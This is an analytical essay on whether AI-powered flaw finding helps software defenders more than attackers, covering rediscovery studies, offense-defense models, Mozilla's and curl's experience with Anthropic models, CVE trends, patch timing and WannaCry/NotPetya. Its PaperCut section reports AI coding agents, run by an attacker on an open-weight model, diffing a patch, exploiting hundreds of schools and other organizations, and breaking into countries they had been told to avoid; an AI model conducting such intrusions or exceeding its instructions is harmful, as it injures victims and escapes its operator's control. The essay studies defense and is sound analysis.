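Eric Rescorla looked for signs that finding flaws uses them up in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005). He used a government database to track how quickly people found flaws in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. His assumptions mostly favored finding a benefit, but he still saw no clear decline in the rate of discovery. Since publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it, Rescorla doubted that searching for flaws was worth the effort.

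Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter got a more hopeful answer from better data. For *Milk or Wine* (2006), which covered 15 releases of OpenBSD over seven and a half years, they traced 140 flaws through the system's code history to find when each had entered. About 62 percent of the flaws had been there from the beginning, and people reported these old flaws less and less often. Using a statistical model, Ozment and Schechter estimated that the rate of these reports fell from one every 20 days to one every 42, and that people had found about two-thirds of the original flaws.

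So the old code was improving, but slowly. People took more than two and a half years to report the first half of the old flaws found during the study. Fewer reports could also mean that fewer people were looking. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found had remained in the code through most of the study period and for two decades afterward.

### Finding the same flaw twice

A more direct test is to measure how often someone else finds a flaw that one person already knows about. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied records of more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), they estimated that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the flaws in such a stockpile each year. An exploit and its flaw lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming public.

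Trey Herr, Schneier and Christopher Morris published a much higher estimate the same year in *Taking Stock*. To find flaws that two people had reported, they searched more than 4,300 records of flaws in Firefox, Chrome, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. They concluded that people independently rediscover 15 to 20 percent of flaws within a year.

These estimates could both be right because they cover different kinds of flaws. Herr and colleagues counted reported flaws in popular products that many people search for flaws, often for rewards. RAND studied flaws held by professionals who kept them secret and had good reason to prefer ones that others would miss. RAND's lower figure is probably closer to the truth for stopping spies, while the higher one may be closer for stopping criminals who use common tools.

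Both place real software between Anderson's extremes. By his formula, a 15 to 20 percent chance of rediscovery in a year means that other searchers spend about 0.16M to 0.22M hours searching in that year. They would need 3M hours to have a 95 percent chance of finding a given flaw, which is roughly 13 to 18 times as much searching. Starting from RAND's figure, they would need about 50 times as much. Those increases were out of reach when every hour of searching required an expert, but they look less far-fetched when a model does the searching.

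The calculation is too optimistic if the remaining flaws keep getting harder to find. Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk studied this for fuzzing, which automatically feeds a program altered inputs until something crashes. Their paper, *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (2020), drew on more than four years of computing time spent testing almost 300 open-source programs. Twice as many machines found the same bugs in half the time, but finding each additional bug within a day could require doubling the number of machines again. At that rate, a defender with 1,000 times an attacker's computing power finds only about ten more bugs than the attacker in the same time.

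This result is also partly good news for defenders. They need to find only the flaws that attackers will find, and repeating somebody else's discovery takes little computing power. A defender who runs the attacker's fuzzer on more machines will find nearly every flaw the attacker finds with it. The defender loses this advantage if the attacker has a better tool, or a human expert who can reason about code that the fuzzer never reaches.

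### When both sides search harder

If AI makes searching cheaper for everyone, it isn't obvious who gains. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe addressed this in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). In a simple version of their model, a program has n flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with probability p. Defenders patch the flaws they find. An attacker can use a flaw only if he has found it and the defenders haven't, which has probability p(1 − p). The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is therefore

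1 − (1 − p(1 − p))ⁿ.

Suppose there are ten flaws. If each side finds 5 percent of them, the attacker has a 39 percent chance of getting in. If each finds half, the chance rises to 94 percent, because the attacker finds several flaws and the defenders still miss many of them. If each finds 99 percent, the chance drops to 9 percent. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern, in which more investment on both sides first helps attackers and later helps defenders, offensive-then-defensive scaling.

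Defenders may have to find nearly every flaw to reach the later stage. With a thousand flaws, they are still almost certain to lose after finding 99 percent, and they have to find 99.99 percent to bring the attacker's chance of success back down to about 9 percent. The model also assumes that both sides' efforts grow together, that a patch protects everyone immediately, and that nobody adds new flaws.

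Anderson's example can show how much a head start would matter under the same assumptions. Suppose AI makes searching a thousand times faster, so M falls from a billion hours to a million, and Paddy and Brian get the AI on the same day. Paddy, who used to find one flaw a year, now finds about 100 before Brian does, most of them in the first five weeks. After that he finds almost nothing, because Brian has already found nearly all the rest. If Brian gets the AI three months earlier, Paddy finds only about eight flaws first, and if Brian gets it six months earlier, Paddy probably finds none.

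That is close to the strongest possible case for going first. But it requires Brian to fix more than 600,000 flaws in the first five weeks, and it leaves out Böhme and Falk's result that the last flaws take far more work to find than the early ones. Whether a head start works this well in practice depends heavily on whether AI can find nearly all the flaws in a large program.

### Firefox

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has published the most detailed account of an attempt to find flaws first. In early 2026, Anthropic researchers searched Firefox for two weeks with Claude Opus 4.6 and found 22 flaws. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Mozilla then tried an early version of Mythos Preview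 and fixed 271 more flaws in Firefox 150.

According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), 180 of the 271 flaws were high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws from all sources that April. It fixed 20 to 30 a month in 2025, so it fixed more that month than in all of 2025.

A flaw can be rated high-severity even if an attacker couldn't have used it. Mozilla bases the rating largely on how the program crashes and doesn't usually build an exploit to check. And because Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, an attacker usually needs more than one flaw.

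Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* nevertheless predicts a decisive win for defenders. Attackers, who need only one way in, used to benefit from flaws that human experts could find and automated tools couldn't. Cheap machine search removes much of that advantage. Mozilla's developers also saw no flaw in the model's results that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. They take this as a sign that better models won't uncover new kinds of flaw. They conclude that the defects in Firefox are finite and that defenders will soon be able to find them all.

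Others reject the premise that flaws are finite. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) presents a program constructed to have infinitely many vulnerabilities, and cites an argument by Jonathan Spring and Phyllis Illari that undiscovered flaws are unlimited for practical purposes. Like Cohen's theorem about virus scanners, this proof is about what programs can be like, and Firefox may be nothing like the program in the proof. But a finite number of flaws doesn't help Mozilla much either, since Brian had almost no chance in Anderson's example with only a million flaws.

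Mozilla's results so far don't show how many flaws are left. If the first search had found nearly all of them, the second could not have found twelve times as many. About two weeks after the Firefox 150 announcement, Mozilla's engineers wrote that they had still not found them all. They had mostly been scanning parts of the code that looked likely to contain flaws.

Researchers at Arizona State University had a similar experience with the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, finding hundreds more flaws each time they improved their method. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* reported that Yan Shoshitaishvili and his students first found about 300 flaws using older GPT models, compared with 479 attributed to Mythos. A better workflow raised the count to about 600, and training the models on the properties of past flaws raised it to roughly 1,000. By then the students couldn't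 write reports fast enough.

Comparing two searches for flaws would give a better estimate of how many remain than counting the finds from one. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking a catch, releasing it and checking what share of the next catch is marked. Similarly, if a second, independent search finds 100 flaws and the first search had already found half of them, the first search probably found about half of the total.

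The closest thing to such a test comes from Davi Ottenheimer, a security consultant who considers the warnings about Mythos to be marketing. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) reported that he ran two of Anthropic's cheaper models for two minutes, at a cost of 75 cents, and found eight flaws, two of which Mythos had also found. Taken at face value, that overlap would mean Mythos had found a quarter of all the flaws, but with only eight flaws to compare, the true overlap could be anywhere from 3 to 65 percent. Ottenheimer's models also came from the same company as Mythos and may tend to find the same flaws, which would make the overlap too high.

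People who search for flaws with the same tools can find the same ones. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, now gets duplicate reports because several people run the same tools on his code. If attackers use the same few AI models as everyone else, they will find many of the flaws that defenders find, so each patch will be more likely to block a real attack. But they will also find the flaws that defenders haven't fixed yet.

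### A program that keeps yielding flaws

Stenberg publishes almost everything about curl's security, so outsiders can follow the discovery of flaws over several months. In May 2026 a Mythos scan of curl found one vulnerability, according to Heise's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*. Curl's developers had been scanning the code with other tools for years, so the result could easily have suggested that curl was running out of flaws.

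By June 12 the curl project had eighteen confirmed flaws waiting for its next release, five more than a week earlier. The October release fixed 22, according to Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*. That was about a tenth as many as all earlier releases had fixed over nearly thirty years. One of the 22, reported by Anthropic, was curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023. The Mythos scan had missed it, unless the flaw entered the code after May.

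In November a free scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects sent curl 45 more supposed vulnerabilities at once. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) guessed that other people with capable models would have found the same ones if curl hadn't asked for the scan. By mid-month he had confirmed five as vulnerabilities and judged nearly all the rest to be ordinary bugs. Reports then dropped off, and none of the eight that curl received in the week to November 21 was a real vulnerability. But Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of December 5, 2026 reported another 25 findings from the scanner and 19 confirmed flaws awaiting release.

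Severity may matter more than the number of flaws. Anthropic's scanner rated 44 of its 45 November findings as low severity, and all 25 in the next batch were low too. Perhaps the serious flaws in curl are running out before the trivial ones, which would be very good for its users. But October's high-severity flaw counts against this, and a few months of data from one unusually well-kept program can't show much about other programs.

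### Record counts

Most publicly reported flaws get a number in a catalog called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, or CVE. The catalog recorded about 40,700 flaws in 2024 and 48,185 in 2025. By October 25, 2026, the year's count had reached 88,770, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning*. September added 15,074, more than three times as many as a year earlier. DefectDojo sells software for managing flaws, but it took these numbers from the US government's database.

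The number of flaws being found is not falling, but it can rise even as fewer flaws remain. Fishing fleets can land more each year while the fish run out, as long as they keep adding boats, so biologists track the catch per boat. The equivalent here would be the number of serious flaws the same model finds per hour of searching, which the CVE count doesn't measure.

The count also reflects changes in record-keeping. Gamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) found that publications through April were 46 percent above the forecast from FIRST, an association of security response teams. It attributed almost all of the excess to two organizations that had greatly expanded their reporting. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that some organizations were clearing backlogs and that many open-source projects were getting sustained attention for the first time.

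Despite the extra flaws, FIRST's June update found that the number of flaws known to be exploited, or likely to be, had stayed largely flat. In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026), a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck said that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them. The 1 percent in the title is hard to interpret, because defenders may have patched the other 99 percent in time, or attackers might never have found them anyway.

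By autumn, Google had found that exploitation had grown by almost 100 percent, according to *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026). This doesn't strictly contradict FIRST, whose figures came months earlier and may have measured something different. The increase would also fit the first stage of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which better searching on both sides favors attackers, but several other explanations would fit too.

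### New code

Even a complete search of today's Firefox would miss the flaws that programmers add next month. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models software as a stock of undiscovered flaws, U, that keeps refilling:

dU/dt = η − χ − kλU.

Here η is the number of new flaws per year, and χ is the number that disappear without anyone finding them, for example because a company retires or redesigns old code. People find each remaining flaw at a rate λ, which AI multiplies by k. The stock stops changing when

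U = (η − χ) / kλ.

As long as new flaws arrive faster than old ones disappear unfound, U, the number of unfound flaws, never reaches zero. But it can become much smaller. Suppose programmers add 1,000 flaws a year, none disappear unfound, and defenders take five years on average to find each one. U settles at 5,000. If AI makes defenders ten times faster, U falls to 500, and the average flaw lasts six months. If AI-assisted programming also triples the number of new flaws, U settles at 1,500, still far below the original 5,000.

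Attackers will get faster too. If they also search ten times as fast, they will find as many flaws as before, because only a tenth as many remain to be found. But each flaw will stay useful to them for an average of six months instead of five years. In software that keeps changing, equal progress on both sides therefore shortens the time attackers can use each flaw, provided that patches reach users promptly. It doesn't give defenders the near-total victory that Garfinkel and Dafoe's model allows.

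Nobody has a good estimate of how AI is changing η. DefectDojo cites a survey of 831 engineers in which 97 percent used AI coding assistants, so the amount of new code is probably rising quickly. In 2025 the security company Veracode gave more than 100 models 80 programming tasks chosen because they allow common security mistakes. The models introduced a flaw in 45 percent of cases. Veracode did not give human programmers the same tasks for comparison, and models have improved a lot since then.

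Developers can search new code for flaws before anyone else is running it, an advantage they lack with old code. Mozilla plans to have models scan each change to Firefox as it arrives. If scanning catches most new flaws before release, developers get a head start with every version, even when attackers have equally good models. Defenders would then depend less on having a model a few months before everyone else and more on using one on every change. Open-source projects benefit less, because attackers can often read their changes as soon as the developers do.

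Much new software will never get that attention. FIRST's forecasters expect people to have AI write small programs for a single job and then throw them away, and most flaws in those programs will never appear in any catalog. Mozilla's developers expect to find every flaw in Firefox, partly because people designed it in pieces that others can understand. They warn that if AI writes more and more of a large program and nobody keeps it understandable, its flaws could grow more complex faster than models get better at finding them.

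## Patching: how fixes reach users and inform attackers

Mozilla fixed 423 flaws in Firefox in April 2026, but the fixes protected users only after the new version reached their computers. Patching directly tests the conversion premise, because defenders already have the remedy and only need to install it before attackers use the flaw. Releasing the patch also starts a race, because attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes.

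### The life of a flaw

Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000), in *Windows of Vulnerability*, divided the life of a software flaw into stages. A flaw's life begins when a vendor releases software containing it. Someone then discovers the flaw and discloses it to others. After that, in no fixed order, the vendor corrects it, news of it spreads, and somebody "scripts" it by writing a tool or recipe that lets people with little skill exploit it. The flaw dies when hardly any vulnerable machines remain or attackers lose interest.

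They traced three cases through reports that victims had sent to CERT/CC, a response center at Carnegie Mellon University. One flaw was in phf, a small program included with popular web servers for looking up names and phone numbers. Its discoverer published the details in February 1996, and advisories explaining the fix followed within weeks. A script for exploiting the flaw appeared in June. Reported intrusions jumped in August and continued until November 1998. Two flaws in a mail server had a similar history. Administrators of BIND, which translates internet names into numerical addresses, patched faster, but attackers kept breaking in for about six months.

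The researchers had expected intrusions to climb after disclosure and fall once a patch came out. In all three cases, though, the patch had been available for at least a month before victims reported intrusions. Mass attacks came after a script automated the exploit. Administrators could have prevented almost all the reported intrusions by installing available patches. The reports came only from victims who noticed an intrusion and chose to report it, so they probably represent attacks by amateurs better than attacks by spies.

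For *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș of Symantec's research laboratory searched records from 11 million PCs for malicious files that had exploited a flaw before it became public. They found 18 of these zero-days, including 11 that nobody had previously identified as such. Attackers had used them for an average of 312 days before disclosure, mostly against a small number of machines. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of up to 100,000.

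Disclosure therefore came about ten months too late for the few people skilled attackers had targeted, and the danger to everyone else began then. If an AI model finds a flaw that spies are already using, the patch ends their campaign. If nobody else knew about the flaw, the patch reveals it to attackers and leaves people who don't install the patch worse off.

### Learning from the patch

A patch replaces part of a program, so anyone who has both the old and new versions can compare them. If the new version checks the length of a name before copying it and the old one doesn't, the missing check is probably the flaw. An attacker can then study a few changed passages instead of searching the whole program. Leaving details of the flaw out of the announcement doesn't prevent this, and it makes it harder for users to judge how urgent the patch is.

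David Brumley and colleagues showed in 2008 that software could do much of this work. Their system compared the old and patched versions of five Microsoft programs and produced an exploit for each, though some of the exploits only crashed the program. The researchers didn't expect the method to work every time, but they thought defenders should assume that attackers had something like it. They were particularly worried about Windows Update, which delivered patches to different users at different times, because someone who got a patch early could use it to attack those still waiting. As one remedy, they considered sending everyone an encrypted patch and then releasing the short key to all of them at once.

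Patches help only if people install them promptly. In *The Attack of the Clones* (2015), Antonio Nappa and colleagues followed 1,593 flaws in ten common desktop programs across 8.4 million PCs. Half the vulnerable machines typically had a patch after about 45 days. By the time an exploit appeared, the median share of patched machines was at most 14 percent. Some flaws were in code that several programs shared, the "clones" of the title. After one vendor patched a shared flaw, another might take up to 118 days to do the same, and attackers could learn from the first patch how to attack the second vendor's customers.

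### Who pays for insecure software

In the 2001 paper with the Paddy and Brian example, Ross Anderson also argued that bad security often has less to do with technology than with who pays for failure. When a customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible. British banks grew careless and suffered more fraud than American banks, even though they spent more on security.

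Software vendors have been more like the British banks, because their licenses usually disclaim liability for customers' losses from flaws. They also have good reasons to release products quickly. People want the software everyone else uses and find it expensive to switch, so the first product to become popular may dominate for years. Buyers can see a product's features but can't easily judge its security, so a careful vendor has trouble charging more. Anderson summed up the resulting attitude as shipping on Tuesday and getting it right by version 3.

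Patches make that strategy cheaper. In *Sell First, Fix Later* (2006), Ashish Arora, Jonathan Caulkins and Rahul Telang modeled a company choosing when to release a product. A carmaker has to pay to repair every car it recalls, but a software company can write one patch and copy it at almost no cost. The more customers it has, the more it gains by releasing early with more bugs and fixing them later. This isn't necessarily bad for society, since customers get useful software sooner. In the model, a monopolist released its product later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society.

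Customers pay to install a patch, even if the vendor can copy it for free. Suppose a vendor spends $50,000 writing a patch, and 100,000 companies each spend two hours testing and installing it at $50 an hour. Together, the customers pay $10 million, 200 times as much as the vendor.

Customers don't bear all the harm from their own delays either, because an attacker may use one company's unpatched server to attack someone else. Incentives can also conflict inside a company. The security engineer Adam Shostack pointed out that companies judge IT departments by how rarely systems go down and security departments by how rarely intruders get in. A patch can break a system immediately, while the break-in it is meant to prevent may never happen, so the IT department has a reason to wait.

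### When waiting is rational

Shostack was also one of the six authors of Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, who tried to calculate how long to wait. They argued that administrators who delayed were often making a rational choice. As a patch ages, other users discover whether it is faulty, so installing it becomes safer. Meanwhile attackers acquire exploits, so going without it becomes more dangerous. An administrator should patch on the first day t when

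p_fail(t) × R + I ≤ p_breach(t) × B.

On the left, p_fail is the chance that the patch has an unnoticed fault, R is the cost of recovering from a bad patch, and I is the cost of installing it. On the right, p_breach is the chance of a break-in without the patch, and B is the cost of recovering from a break-in.

To estimate the chance that a patch is faulty, Beattie and colleagues examined 136 entries in the CVE catalog from 1999 to 2001, of which 112 had patches. Vendors later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches, or about 18 percent. Half of the faulty patches were discovered within 17.5 days, but one took 500 days. Discoveries slowed after about 10 days and again after about 30, so the researchers recommended patching at one of those points.

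The researchers based those delays only on the record of bad patches. They had no usable figures for p_breach and told administrators to estimate their own. LWN's *When should one apply security patches?* (2002) pointed out that the answer would differ for a flaw attackers were already exploiting. The advice also depends on other people patching sooner, because if everybody waited 30 days, nobody would find the bad patches during that time, as the researchers admitted in a footnote.

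A simplified version that adds up the two expected losses shows how much attackers' speed matters. Assume that 18 percent of patches are bad, that half of the remaining faults come to light every 17.5 days, that recovering from a bad patch costs $10,000, and that a break-in costs $100,000. On day t, waiting one more day reduces the expected loss from a bad patch by about

$10,000 × 0.18 × (ln 2 / 17.5) × 2^(−t/17.5) ≈ $71 × 2^(−t/17.5).

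Waiting also adds a day's risk of a break-in, so the administrator should stop waiting when that risk costs more than the delay saves.

| Daily chance of a break-in | Expected cost of one more day | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | $20 | 32 days |
| 1 in 2,500 | $40 | 15 days |
| 1 in 1,250 | $80 | none |

Each doubling of the daily risk shortens the best delay before patching by 17.5 days, until the delay reaches zero. Halving the share of bad patches has the same effect, so vendors can get customers to patch sooner by testing patches more carefully.

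This example assumes that the danger starts immediately. In the cases that Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh studied, defenders had at least a month to patch, and waiting that long added very little risk. A 30-day delay made sense then, but it would be reckless against attackers who start on the fourth day.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

The US National Security Agency developed an exploit, EternalBlue, for a flaw in Windows file sharing. According to the *Washington Post*, the agency used it for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had stolen the exploit. Microsoft released a patch on March 14, 2017. On April 14, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue.

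WannaCry appeared on May 12, 59 days after the patch was released. The ransomware used EternalBlue to spread like a worm and demanded $300 in bitcoin. Within days, it had infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

England's hospitals were among the worst affected. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services, and the health service estimated that it led to about 19,000 canceled appointments. The health service's own IT agency had told trusts to install the patch in March and April. The antivirus company Kaspersky found that about 98 percent of the infected machines it saw ran Windows 7, for which the patch had been available for two months. Many people instead blamed Windows XP, for which Microsoft no longer released free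 patches.

Marcus Hutchins stopped the outbreak that afternoon, partly by luck. He noticed that WannaCry tried to contact an unregistered web address, so he registered it to track the infections. The worm turned out to shut itself down whenever it could reach that address.

The next outbreak, on June 27, was much more destructive. Russian military hackers had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and used its update system to deliver malware called NotPetya to its customers. Inside each company, NotPetya spread through EternalBlue and a related stolen exploit. It also collected passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to log in to others. NotPetya could therefore infect a whole network of patched machines from one unpatched computer or one copy of M.E.Doc. It displayed a ransom demand, but the attackers had no way to restore the files.

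The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, and lost between $250 million and $300 million. A former White House official put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion. *Wired* reported that Maersk had approved and budgeted for a security overhaul before the attack. But the company didn't count the overhaul toward its senior IT managers' bonuses, and they never completed it.

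NotPetya came 105 days after the patch and 46 days after WannaCry had made the flaw famous, so defenders knew which flaw to fix and had the means to fix it. For WannaCry, H in the earlier inequality was the 59 days between the patch and the attack, and c, the time defenders needed to install the patch, was longer at thousands of organizations. Two more months would probably have helped some of them, but those that had ignored WannaCry were unlikely to use the time to patch. Because NotPetya could spread from a single vulnerable machine, a company that had patched 99 percent of its computers might still lose nearly all of them.

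### How fast companies patch

Verizon's annual report on data breaches suggests that patching has slowed recently. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* summarized the 2026 edition, whose patching data came from more than 13,000 organizations. The median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. Organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited, down from 38 percent a year earlier. Attackers got in by exploiting flaws in 31 percent of breaches, up from 20 percent. According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), exploited flaws overtook stolen passwords as the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 years.

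Defenders were working harder than before. The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with patching records, in which each flaw on each machine counts separately. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that the total for catalogued flaws grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million over four years. The number still unpatched after 28 days grew from 31 million to 184 million, so the unpatched share fell from 45 percent to 35 percent, though it had been as low as 27 percent in 2024.

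Defenders are fixing more flaws every year while their backlog grows, which looks a lot like escalation. But Qualys, which sells automated patching, would also record more flaws if it scanned more machines. Verizon's researchers attributed the rise in exploitation more to companies falling behind on patches than to attackers' use of AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. Their data ended in October 2025, before the latest models appeared.

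Companies don't seem to have become much faster at patching in twenty years. *Monthly Patch Release Schedules* cites data from 2004, when companies took 21 days to patch half of their vulnerable machines. In 2025, Qualys found that companies had fixed 65 percent of cases after 28 days. The two figures cover different flaws, and the recent one covers only those the government had already warned about.

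### How fast attackers exploit flaws

Two prominent measures of attackers' speed seem to contradict each other. Mandiant's average time between a patch and the first exploitation of the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Kutscher estimates −7 days for 2025, meaning that exploitation began a week before the patch on average. But Garrity (2026), in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found a median of 80 days between a flaw's publication and the first known exploitation, down from 120 days in 2025.

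Part of the difference comes from comparing a mean with a median. Suppose attackers first exploit three flaws 90, 60 and 20 days before their patches, and four others 10, 20, 35 and 56 days after. The mean time from patch to first exploitation is −7 days, and the median is 10. A few zero-days that attackers used for months before a patch can make the mean negative even if attackers exploited most flaws only after the patch.

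The two companies also count different flaws. Mandiant (2026) draws its figures from investigations of targeted attacks, where zero-days are common. VulnCheck includes every flaw newly reported as exploited, however old, so a flaw published in 2021 that attackers first use in 2026 enters its data with a delay of about five years. A third of the flaws VulnCheck added in the first half of 2026 were in website management systems, many of them in WordPress plugins. Mandiant also measures from the patch's release, while VulnCheck measures from the flaw's entry in the CVE catalog.

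According to Garrity, attackers had exploited 23 percent of the flaws in VulnCheck's data on or before the day of publication. Verizon's 43 days refer to flaws that attackers are known to use, so the attacks may have begun before a company started patching. Comparing VulnCheck's 80 days with Verizon's 43 therefore doesn't show that defenders usually finish in time. The American cybersecurity agency CISA now tells federal agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days.

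A negative mean doesn't make patching pointless either, because Bilge and Dumitraș found that most attacks came after disclosure, even when the flaw had been a zero-day. But installing a patch doesn't remove an intruder who has already used the flaw. Mascellino (2026) reported in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* that when Citrix patched two actively exploited flaws in September 2026, Mandiant's Charles Carmakal advised customers to check their systems for intruders before updating.

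The best evidence that AI is helping attackers learn from patches comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). Attackers exploited an average of 10.5 flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026. Zero-days rose only from 8 a month to 11, according to Mascellino. So the number of flaws first exploited after disclosure nearly tripled, from about 2.5 a month to 7.

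Google's researchers suggest that attackers may find AI easier to use for comparing patches and reading announcements than for searching for new flaws. Their example is a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that a security company's AI had found (Greig, 2026, *Google*). One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more had joined within seven.

VulnCheck's data doesn't show the same acceleration. In the first half of 2026, attackers targeted about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, roughly as many as in 2024 and 2025. Google tracks far fewer flaws, so a change among serious attackers might be visible in its data but be hard to see in VulnCheck's. Google's figures also include July and August, and zero-days alone jumped to 22 in August. If attackers began using AI this way on a large scale only in the summer, VulnCheck's first-half figures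 wouldn't show it.

### The PaperCut campaign

PaperCut makes print-management software that is especially popular with schools. On August 27, 2026, it published an advisory about two flaws in the versions that customers run on their own servers. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, used one attacker's own files to reconstruct, almost minute by minute, one such attack that followed.

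The attacker, probably a Russian speaker, created an empty workspace at 14:44 UTC on August 31. He used Codex, OpenAI's software for running coding agents, but connected it to an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek instead of OpenAI's models. The agents downloaded the advisory and both the old and new versions of PaperCut, compared them, and built a practice network to test their exploit. Meanwhile, they assembled a list of targets. The first real victim, an organization in Australia, was compromised at 18:39, just under four hours after he started. About two hours later, the attacker had complete control of its network.

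The full campaign began the next morning with hundreds of agents. They broke into 11 organizations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the end of September 2, they had compromised at least 440 PaperCut systems in 48 countries, including systems at 395 organizations that GreyNoise could identify. Almost half of the systems belonged to schools, universities and other educational organizations. The attacker had told the agents to avoid 28 countries, but they broke into systems in several of those countries.

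Blackpoint Cyber, which also studied the files, concluded in *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* that AI had mainly saved the attacker work. The methods were familiar, but the agents kept notes on what had failed, sorted the failures by cause, changed their programs and tried again. A skilled team could have done the same, but probably more slowly and certainly with more people.

Defenders had more time to patch before earlier mass attacks. In *Timely Patching*, a July 2001 mailing list discussion, Cowan (2001) quotes an administrator complaining that the Code Red worm was spreading a month after Microsoft released a patch.

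| Attack | Time since the patch or advisory |
|---|---|
| Code Red (2001) | about a month |
| Slammer (2003) | about six months |
| Blaster (2003) | 26 days |
| WannaCry (2017) | 59 days |
| PaperCut campaign (2026) | 4 days |

Five well-known attacks don't establish a trend, and the PaperCut campaign wasn't a worm. But the four days overstate how long defenders can expect to have. The attacker apparently didn't start until near the end of that time, and a similar operator who started as soon as the advisory came out could have had a victim the same evening. A 30-day delay, or even a 10-day one, would have left a school exposed for the entire campaign.

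Other defenses still limited the damage. GreyNoise saw the attacker take complete control of only 12 organizations' networks, and a web firewall stopped at least one attack at the start. But the attacker hadn't yet followed up on many of the other break-ins, so the number might have risen if GreyNoise and its partners hadn't warned the victims.

The campaign also bears on the lead premise, because it shows that a head start in finding flaws may disappear as soon as a patch comes out. From then on, defenders depend on how quickly they can install the patch. The attacker didn't need to steal a restricted model or get around its safeguards. An open-weight model was good enough once PaperCut's patch revealed where to look, so holding back the best flaw-finding models wouldn't have stopped him.

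### Automatic updates

Vendors have largely solved this problem for browsers by installing updates automatically. Google's Chrome has downloaded and installed its updates in the background since 2008. Thomas Duebendorfer of Google and Stefan Frei of ETH Zurich compared browsers in *Why Silent Updates Boost Web Browser Security* (2009). Three weeks after a new release, 97 percent of Chrome users had it, compared with 85 percent of Firefox users, whose browser at the time asked permission to update. Opera, whose users had to download and install each new version manually, reached 24 percent.

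The browsers had different users, and one of the researchers worked for Google, but a gap of 73 percentage points is far too large to explain that way. Nappa and colleagues likewise found much shorter delays for programs that updated automatically.

Automatic updates come close to giving defenders a durable advantage. They don't prevent zero-day attacks, and the vendor has to keep writing patches, but each update takes the user almost no effort and leaves attackers much less time to exploit what they learn from it. They also shift the decision to install from users to the vendor, which is better placed to make it. A vendor will hear immediately if a patch breaks a million computers, so it has a strong reason to test its patches, while a user who forgets to install one may never learn of the harm that resulted.

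Beattie and colleagues' advice depends on somebody installing each patch first. Vendors can deal with this by sending an update to a small share of users, watching for crashes, and then sending it to everyone else. Attackers who get the early copy can start comparing it with the old version, as Brumley and colleagues warned, but a rollout that takes a few days still leaves them much less time than the 45 days that Nappa and colleagues measured.

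Finding a flaw with AI can therefore help defenders much more in one product than in another. Mozilla can fix hundreds of flaws in Firefox and protect most of its users within days. A company that makes software for hospital servers can fix just as many, but its customers may take months to install the patches while attackers study them.

Those customers often have good reasons to refuse automatic updates. An unexpected restart is dangerous on a machine that monitors patients, and regulators may have certified a medical device only in a particular configuration. NotPetya also arrived through M.E.Doc's update system, so companies were infected because they installed its updates promptly. Attackers have concentrated on products that companies still update by hand. Mascellino reports that 14 percent of the flaws attackers exploited in 2026 were in security appliances and other equipment at the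 edge of company networks.

AI could help by testing patches. If a model could install each one on a copy of the hospital's system and find the faults before the staff did, p_fail would drop and the hospital would have less reason to wait. In the earlier example with a daily break-in risk of 1 in 5,000, catching half of the bad patches would cut the best delay from 32 days to 15, and catching three-quarters would cut it to zero.

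## What defenders have done with a head start

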